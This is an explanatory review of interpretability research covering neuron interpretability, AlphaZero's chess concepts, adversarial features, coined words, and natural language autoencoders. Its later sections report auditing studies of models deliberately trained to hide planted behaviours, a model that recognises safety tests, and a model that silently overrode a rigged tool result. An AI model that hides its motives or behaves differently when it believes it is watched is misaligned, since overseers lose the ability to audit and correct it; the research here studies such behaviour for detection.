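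He also retrained InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. After this change, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had neurons for broad categories, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars.

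A harsher test shrank one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, each of the ten should have responded to a mixture of unrelated features. Gao reports that all ten were clear but broader than before. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles. This is good evidence that crowding need not produce arbitrary mixtures. However, it comes from a fairly early layer, where most features are simple shapes that merge naturally. Unrelated features such as DNA and Arabic seem harder to combine into one clear neuron.

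Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then extends to neighbouring ones. One language model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

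Under superposition, researchers can predict almost nothing about a neuron's other responses from one of them, because the network could have packed its features in many equally good ways. Under recursive generalization, each response should be similar to at least one other. This is hard to test fairly because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things. A more convincing test would be to record how a neuron developed in one training run, then use that pattern to predict new responses.

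In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In models of this kind, each neuron computes

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = zσ(z).

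Here x is the input to the layer, and g and u are two lists of weights. The first factor acts as a gate. If g·x = 3 and u·x = 2, the activation is 5.7, and if u·x is −2, it is −5.7. With g·x = −3 and u·x = 2, the gate is nearly shut and the activation is only −0.28. A neuron can therefore be strongly positive on one kind of text and strongly negative on another. If positive and negative activations are counted separately, the neuron can respond to both kinds of text without being called polysemantic.

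### Three measurements on a larger model

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), tested these ideas more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts.

They first tested how much the weaker activations matter. In each layer and for each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by 2.9 percent. A loss of 2.00 nats, for example, would rise to 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5 to 12.8 percent. This increase is small on average, but errors on rare or difficult tokens can be much larger.

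Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3 percent and the bottom 3 percent of its range. This matters for interpretation because strong activations are also easier to describe. To find out what a neuron did at these extremes, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For instance, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

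AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The paper tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Detection: a language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: a model used the description to guess the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where it was strongly active. Putting these guesses into the network in place of the silenced neuron recovered 73 percent of the damage that was possible to repair.
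- Synthesis: a model used the description to write new text. This text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 percent is easier to reach than it sounds, because random text is usually about something else. As with the "coffee" feature, a description could do well on this test and still miss some of what the neuron responds to. Simulation is stricter because a description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires as well as when. If silencing a neuron caused 0.0100 of repairable loss and the guesses removed 0.0073 of it, the score would be 73 percent. But the score leaves out weak activations, where descriptions work least well. The synthesised text tests whether the description applies to sentences the researchers did not already have, which top passages cannot do.

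### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron's inputs are only half of what it does. When it fires, it also adds a fixed list of numbers w, multiplied by its activation a, to the running total that all later layers read:

h → h + aw.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute when they fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about John, the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it adds the word "John". The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of when it fires did not mention the name.

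In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, and it suggests that those inputs often have something in common that becomes visible only in the output. Still, whether a neuron that contributes "John" represents one concept or a piece of spelling is partly a matter of definition, since unrelated people can share the name.

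Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This makes it easier to compare neurons in different layers, which researchers had thought might use different codes.

Their second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether neurons are useful in practice. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their descriptions and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had reached a similar result with sparse autoencoders. Neurons have the advantage of needing no additional training or labels.

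For steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons before and after fine-tuning in models deliberately given hidden behaviours, and the changes helped an auditor find those behaviours. In models that were supposed to have "unlearned" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, examining neurons helped show that most of the unlearning methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. These applications support the use of neurons more strongly than a high share of clear descriptions does, because they depend on what the neurons do.

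### Thresholds and the number of jobs

The 90 percent estimate depends on two choices. The first is how weak an activation must be to be ignored. One neuron in Qwen3-32B responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If these activations were 10, 3 and 1, a cut-off of 5 would leave one subject, a cut-off of 2 would leave two, and a cut-off of 0.5 would leave all three. Cammarata says the share varies with this choice, and estimates that about 97 percent of neurons have no arbitrary mixtures when he considers only strong activations in small samples.

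The second difficulty is deciding what counts as one thing. Ocean liners and steam engines could be two topics or a single topic about the technology of a period. Cammarata considers it more important to know why things share a neuron than to count them. That is a sensible priority for someone studying one neuron at a time, but it makes the headline figure hard to confirm or refute. The earlier ratings used different models and standards, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent does not measure how much neurons have improved.

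Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to an October 2026 report by Newsroom America. That description is fairer to the essay, which offers a working hypothesis, than to the companion paper, which reports measurements.

Those measurements also depend on the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues reported sparsity for only one model and left untouched an expert that processes every token. With that expert counted, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12 percent were enough to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise in loss.

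The same study then tested 23 open models. In four families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
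| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The study also found that the router can make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did, so much of the apparent selectivity evidently came from the router sending each expert similar tokens. It is unknown whether this also happens in the model that Goodfire tested.

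### Unfamiliar text and complex behaviour

A description of a neuron can be accurate on ordinary text and fail elsewhere. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts Goodfire had used, and proposed harder ones: random strings of words, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. An earlier example of the problem is BERT's neuron 221, which seemed to respond to songs in one collection of text and to dates in another.

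Testingthewaters also suggested that an explanation should, at a minimum, predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A reader learns little from a Colorado neuron that fires on a passage about Colorado. Shone and Dunlap's work on hidden behaviours comes closer to this standard, because readers can't tell from the prompts alone what fine-tuning changed.

The hardest problem is that most behaviour involves many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although these neurons generally represented related concepts. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.05 to the log-odds of the right answer, which makes its probability 99.3 percent. Silencing any one of them has almost no effect, but silencing them all reduces the probability to 50 percent. Even if each neuron had a clear description, the explanation would still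 have to cover how they combine.

The counts in the table concern the model's predictions as a whole, so they do not show that every explanation needs hundreds of thousands of neurons. A particular behaviour may depend on far fewer. According to inneratom-ai, work from 2025 showed that small circuits of neurons can reproduce a model's behaviour. Researchers disagree about how far such cases extend. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted in the same coverage, estimates that less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings is understood. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it greatly changed the overall picture, and Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question.

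Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was now giving more weight to safety work expected to produce results sooner and to describing models' cognition at other levels of abstraction.

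## AlphaZero's chess concepts and the limits of human vocabulary

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. It never saw a human game, so nothing in its training ensured that its features would match ideas that chess players have names for. Researchers have found many familiar ideas in its network, as well as some apparently unfamiliar ones, which they tried to teach to grandmasters by example, without naming them.

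### From a named concept to a direction

When a concept already has a name, researchers can use labelled examples to look for it in a network. Been Kim and colleagues introduced a standard method for this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To find a direction for "striped", they run photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs through an image classifier. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations in one layer. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

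The next step is to test whether the concept influences a decision, such as labelling a picture "zebra". If f(x) is the layer's activations for picture x, and h computes the zebra score from them, the effect of moving slightly towards "striped" is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

For example, if the gradient ∇h is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so the zebra score rises. The concept's overall score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive, so it doesn't measure how large the effect is. Researchers compare this score with the scores of random directions. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that a concept vector may mix several concepts, depend on where the concept appears in the picture, or have no equivalent in other layers.

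### Human concepts in a self-taught network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for known chess concepts. They took some concepts from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and programmed 116 others, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They probed every layer of the network at many points in training, using up to 100,000 positions from recorded games for each concept. As controls, they probed the raw board and an untrained network.

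For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and typically levelled off by the tenth of 20 blocks. AlphaZero had therefore developed features related to human concepts without any human examples, although the probes cannot show that it used them to choose moves.

AlphaZero's activations did not predict Stockfish's scores perfectly. As AlphaZero grew stronger, they predicted Stockfish's measure of threats better at first, then worse. McGrath and colleagues also examined the largest errors made by a probe for Stockfish's total score. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. AlphaZero's activations presumably reflected the coming capture, which Stockfish's formula did not account for.

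*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drift within another strong chess network. Probes for human concepts were up to 85 percent accurate in early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use unfamiliar concepts, or they may store familiar ones in a form the probes could not detect.

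### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, first released as a preprint in 2023, searched for concepts without using human labels. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagree about the best move.
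2. For each position, take the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and several worse lines that it considered.
3. Find a direction v along which the activations are higher throughout the preferred line than in the worse ones.
4. Find other positions in which the same direction separates the preferred line from a worse one. These are the concept's prototypes.
5. Discard directions that another network cannot learn from their prototypes, or that human games explain as well as AlphaZero's do.

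If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and a worse one, the third step seeks the v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t.

Suppose there are two activations, and their values in the preferred line minus those in the worse line are (2, 0.5) after one move and (1, −0.5) after two. If we require a margin of at least 1, to rule out a vector of zeros, the answer is v = (1, 0), which picks out the only activation that is higher both times. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

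Schut and colleagues tested whether a concept was teachable by using an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. They chose the latest version that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. They trained it to imitate the final version's moves on some of the concept's prototypes, then tested it on others. Students learned more from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The teachability test removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

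The novelty filter compared how well a limited number of directions from human games, and the same number from AlphaZero's games, could reconstruct v. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. Passing means that directions common in AlphaZero's representations of human games describe the concept less well than those from its own games, but it does not prove that no player had ever had the idea.

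### Teaching four grandmasters

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved new ones. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

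| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. The usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for these counts, so the gain is less certain than reported, though still probably more than chance.

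It is harder to tell what the grandmasters learned. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players would be less susceptible to it. The new puzzles could also have been easier. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

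One of the concepts shows why naming them is difficult. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. Another puzzle for the same concept involved a slow queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, but acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what the two positions share. The grandmaster who studied it still went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

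Language models also struggle to explain an engine's moves in existing terms. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had eight models propose properties that distinguished positions after Stockfish's best move from positions after a weaker one. A property such as "Black has a pawn on d6" could fit the examples but also hold in similar positions where the advantage was gone. The score was the lowest accuracy across three groups of eight new positions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1 percent when prompted directly, and 29.6 percent when it used general concepts that it had first tested on 200,000 positions. Taking the lowest accuracy makes the score harsh, but random answers would still average about 35 percent.

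### Patterns that people cannot see

Grandmasters could see the pieces in AlphaZero's examples, but image classifiers can use patterns that people do not notice even when looking directly at them. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) attributes them to "non-robust" features, which predict the label well but are easy to disrupt.

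A feature can be both predictive and fragile. Suppose each of 1,000 pixels is 0.01 brighter than average in cat pictures and 0.01 darker in dog pictures. Random variation of 0.1 per pixel would hide this from a viewer. But the differences from average add up to about 10 for cats and −10 for dogs, while the random variation in the sum is only about 3. Darkening every pixel of a cat picture by 0.02 lowers its sum from about 10 to about −10. If a visible ear brightens 20 pixels by 1 each, it adds 20 to the sum, and the same darkening lowers the total for those pixels by only 0.4.

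To show that classifiers really use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained one on pictures that looked mislabelled:

1. Take a picture, for example of a dog, and pick another label at random, such as "cat".
2. Alter the picture slightly until a trained classifier calls it a cat. To a person, it still looks like a dog.
3. Label it "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

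The new classifier did well on the ordinary pictures. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), only the non-robust features in the altered pictures could predict their random labels. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real cat pictures. In another experiment, the researchers used ordinary training on a dataset that kept mainly the robust features, and the resulting classifier was harder to fool.

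A name can fit a feature on every ordinary photograph and still be wrong. If the feature's top images all show cats, people will call it a cat detector, but it may respond to a faint texture that someone could add to a picture of a dog. Testing the feature on altered pictures could reveal a mistake that more cat photographs would not.

Some of these features may not be completely alien. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many respond to small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. Some adversarial examples may exploit blind spots in one network rather than real patterns in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these "bugs" and notes that the 2019 theory does not cover them.

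### Coining new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes that people and models share new words for concepts that existing words describe badly. A familiar label can hide differences between a model's concept and a human one. Researchers who call a neuron "sentiment", for instance, may assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment, whereas a new name would remind them to check. People can also combine a new word with existing ones, as in "a short answer that is good in the model's sense".

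Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, using pairs of better and worse answers to prompts that contain the word. In one test, they asked Google's Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including the right number, compared with 69 percent for ten random guesses. A word trained to mean "diverse" made the guesses much more varied.

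In these tests, the researchers communicated a human concept to the model. To learn a concept from the model instead, they trained a word on answers that Gemma had rated highly or poorly. When they used this word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. The "extremely not good" answers included refusals, which is a hint about what Gemma rates poorly, but the researchers learned little else about its standards from the word.

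Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. On average, the new words closed 92 percent of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word that produced one-sentence answers, it gave "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also shortened the answers of Gemini, another Google model, so an ordinary English word can affect models in ways people would not expect.

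People already had names for all seven concepts, so this result does not show that new words can convey a concept people lack. A harder test came closer to showing this by using a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when the prompt used the new word and 28 percent of the time when it contained five examples. However, people can use the word to request this property without learning what the property is.

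### Do networks and people converge?

Fewer new words might be needed if better models developed more humanlike concepts. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent data in more similar ways as they improve, even if some train on images and others on text. They suggested this happens because all the data come from the same world. People learn from that world too, so their concepts might also resemble the networks'.

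Much of the evidence that networks' representations converge comes from neighbour overlap. Researchers give two networks matching items, such as photographs and their captions, and list each item's nearest neighbours in each network. If two lists of ten share three items, the overlap is 0.3. Overlap tends to rise as models improve. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and extends this claim to the human brain. But it says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

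Two networks can agree on which items are nearest neighbours but disagree on larger distances. Suppose one network places four items at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 4. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both, but the gap between the two pairs is 9 in one and 2 in the other. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) limits the hypothesis to local neighbourhoods, because correcting for chance similarity removed most of the growth in a global measure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the growth could have disappeared because of how the correction handles the best match across layers, so global convergence is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds some shared global structure, but less convergence when distances must agree more exactly.

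Two networks could agree on every distance and still have different features, because a rotation preserves distances. Peng and colleagues, for example, found that most features of one embedding model had no close counterpart in another.

AlphaZero provides better evidence about convergence with people than most other networks in this debate, because those learned from human text or photographs. Its network developed human chess concepts from self-play alone, which supports convergence. But its representations matched Stockfish's measure of threats less closely as it improved. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap to widen in other fields once systems outperform people, since such systems may rely on ideas nobody has had yet.

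## Describing internal states in ordinary language

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is an autoencoder whose code is a passage of text. One language model turns an activation into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and used it to investigate Claude models before their release, as described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The descriptions have led researchers to faults in training data, but they also contain many false details.

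### From an activation to words and back

The first part, the verbalizer, starts as a copy of the language model under study. It receives a prompt to describe an activation, with the activation itself in place of one token. It writes a few short paragraphs, at most about 500 tokens long. The second part, the reconstructor, is another copy of the model, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description and outputs a list of numbers as long as the original activation.

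If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training tries to make the average of ‖h − R(z)‖² small. All activations are first rescaled to length 1. Earlier autoencoders could calculate how a slight change to each number in the code would affect the error. Words cannot change slightly, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. For the open models, a training step goes as follows:

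1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each one into a vector, and each description earns the reward −‖h − R(z)‖².
3. Training makes the descriptions with above-average rewards more likely.
4. Training also adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error on these descriptions.

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8), and two descriptions lead to reconstructions of (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The squared errors are 0.08 and 0.80, so the verbalizer becomes more likely to write the first description.

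Copies of a language model can't do this at first, because they have never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60 to 80 percent.

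### A rabbit in the activations

When Claude Opus 4.6 continues a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it tends to end the second line with "rabbit". Researchers took the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. An ordinary-language description of this activation mentioned a humorous verse and several possible endings with a rabbit. It also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

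To test whether the rabbit mattered, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference,

Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z).

With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

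Steering towards "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write that word anywhere. Another experiment avoids this problem. Researchers asked the model for an odd number but included a line of code showing that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering in a random direction did, although the edit did not ask for odd numbers. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not reproduce on the public version of the model.

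### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

With a beta-VAE or a sparse autoencoder, someone has to work out after training what each part of the code means. An NLA needs no separate naming step, and its vocabulary is not limited to a fixed set of features. But its users still have to check whether its descriptions are true, because a false description can allow as good a reconstruction as a true one, just as an entangled code for the heart pictures allowed as good a reconstruction as a disentangled one.

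The two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the training on summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the later NLAs for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

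Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a description can pass this test even if its ordinary meaning is false. Suppose the verbalizer names one particular king whenever a text concerns the Korean Joseon dynasty. The reconstructor can learn that this name signals the dynasty and rebuild the activation well, even if the text never mentions the king.

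Results from a similar system support the distinction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from Chalnev's decoder picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but that linear probes classified the same activations better.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) separately measures the usefulness and truth of descriptions from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. In the usefulness test, a language model received only the description and answered questions about the source text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense. In the truth test, a language model compared each claim in the description with the source text.

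| Model described | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the passage was about someone's real name, but it gave the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". The percentages in the last column may somewhat overstate the problem, because the check covers only the source text. For example, a correct report of a plan to write "rabbit" could count as unsupported if the text so far didn't mention a rabbit.

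Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, for Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved, but so did useful information. Because all of these changed over the same training runs, it is unclear whether better reconstruction has to bring more false claims.

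Researchers at Anthropic found some signs that help separate true claims from false ones. Claims about the theme of a text are more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. Deleting a true claim also tends to worsen reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that users still rely mainly on the reconstruction score, which applies to the whole description.

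### Rewarding partial information

Lek and colleagues identified another weakness in the reward, which is that some accurate information earns nothing. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and the description correctly indicates that it is horizontal. If the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the description, the possible errors are 0, 2, 2 and 4, which also average 2. More generally, the lowest possible average error is

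2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Left and right cancel out, as do all four directions together, so μ is zero in both cases.

An alternative, Flow-NLA, turns the reconstructor into a denoiser that receives both the description and a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" identifies right as the correct direction and so earns a reward. On the three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, while false claims increased less and the writing had fewer faults. It still does not reward truth directly, so a false claim that helps with denoising can remain.

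### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they knew roughly what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that could be inferred from the conversation. Scores improved during training for NLAs on three Claude models, though sometimes only modestly, as when the Opus 4.6 NLA's score on a classification test rose from 83 to 86 percent. These results show that the descriptions improved, but they don't show that the tasks require an NLA, because a language model that read the original text would do well on all five tests.

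The audit of Opus 4.6 before its release is more persuasive, because the researchers did not know the answers in advance. Early versions of the model sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. Across five conversations, each with a different reply language, the descriptions mentioned that language early and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

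The descriptions suggested that training had taught the model to guess a user's native language from faint cues. The researchers could check this hypothesis without trusting the descriptions, and they found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

In another case, a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions indicated that it had worked out the answer beforehand. Attribution graphs, which estimate how features of a sparse autoencoder affect an output, supported this account.

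### Signs that a model has recognised a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and its written reasoning may not show that it recognised the test. To look for such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response. A grading model flagged the response if any of the descriptions indicated a test. The grader's judgements matched those of two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 descriptions.

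Anthropic's summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method flagged 16 percent of responses in a test of destructive coding, although none of them mentioned being tested. It flagged 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1 percent in real conversations with users.

The percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of descriptions, independently of one another, it would flag 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22 percent of responses with 50 descriptions each. Such an error rate is unlikely in real conversations, where few responses are flagged, but test questions could produce more false alarms because they look like test questions.

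The researchers therefore also varied how much the situation should seem like a test to the model. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it the other way lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but it can't show how strongly a model represents that it is being tested. On one evaluation, which involved blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer responses than the number that openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant passage.

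### A model with a planted motive

The automated benchmark used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which researchers had planted a motive. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

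An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour. When it could not search the training data, it succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

That is a clear improvement, although the agent with an NLA still failed in at least 85 percent of runs. The NLA also did not help it find significantly more of the individual behaviours. The NLA's success depended on the layer, since descriptions from NLAs trained on later layers did not mention reward models. When the agent could search only the first-stage training data, which contained the invented study, it did well by searching alone, and adding the NLA did not improve its results.

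The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned from the documents about the Oxford study. Some of its descriptions named the study, but they may have come partly from the verbalizer's training instead of the activation. Such descriptions would still help an auditor, but they would be less faithful to the activation.

### Asking questions of an activation

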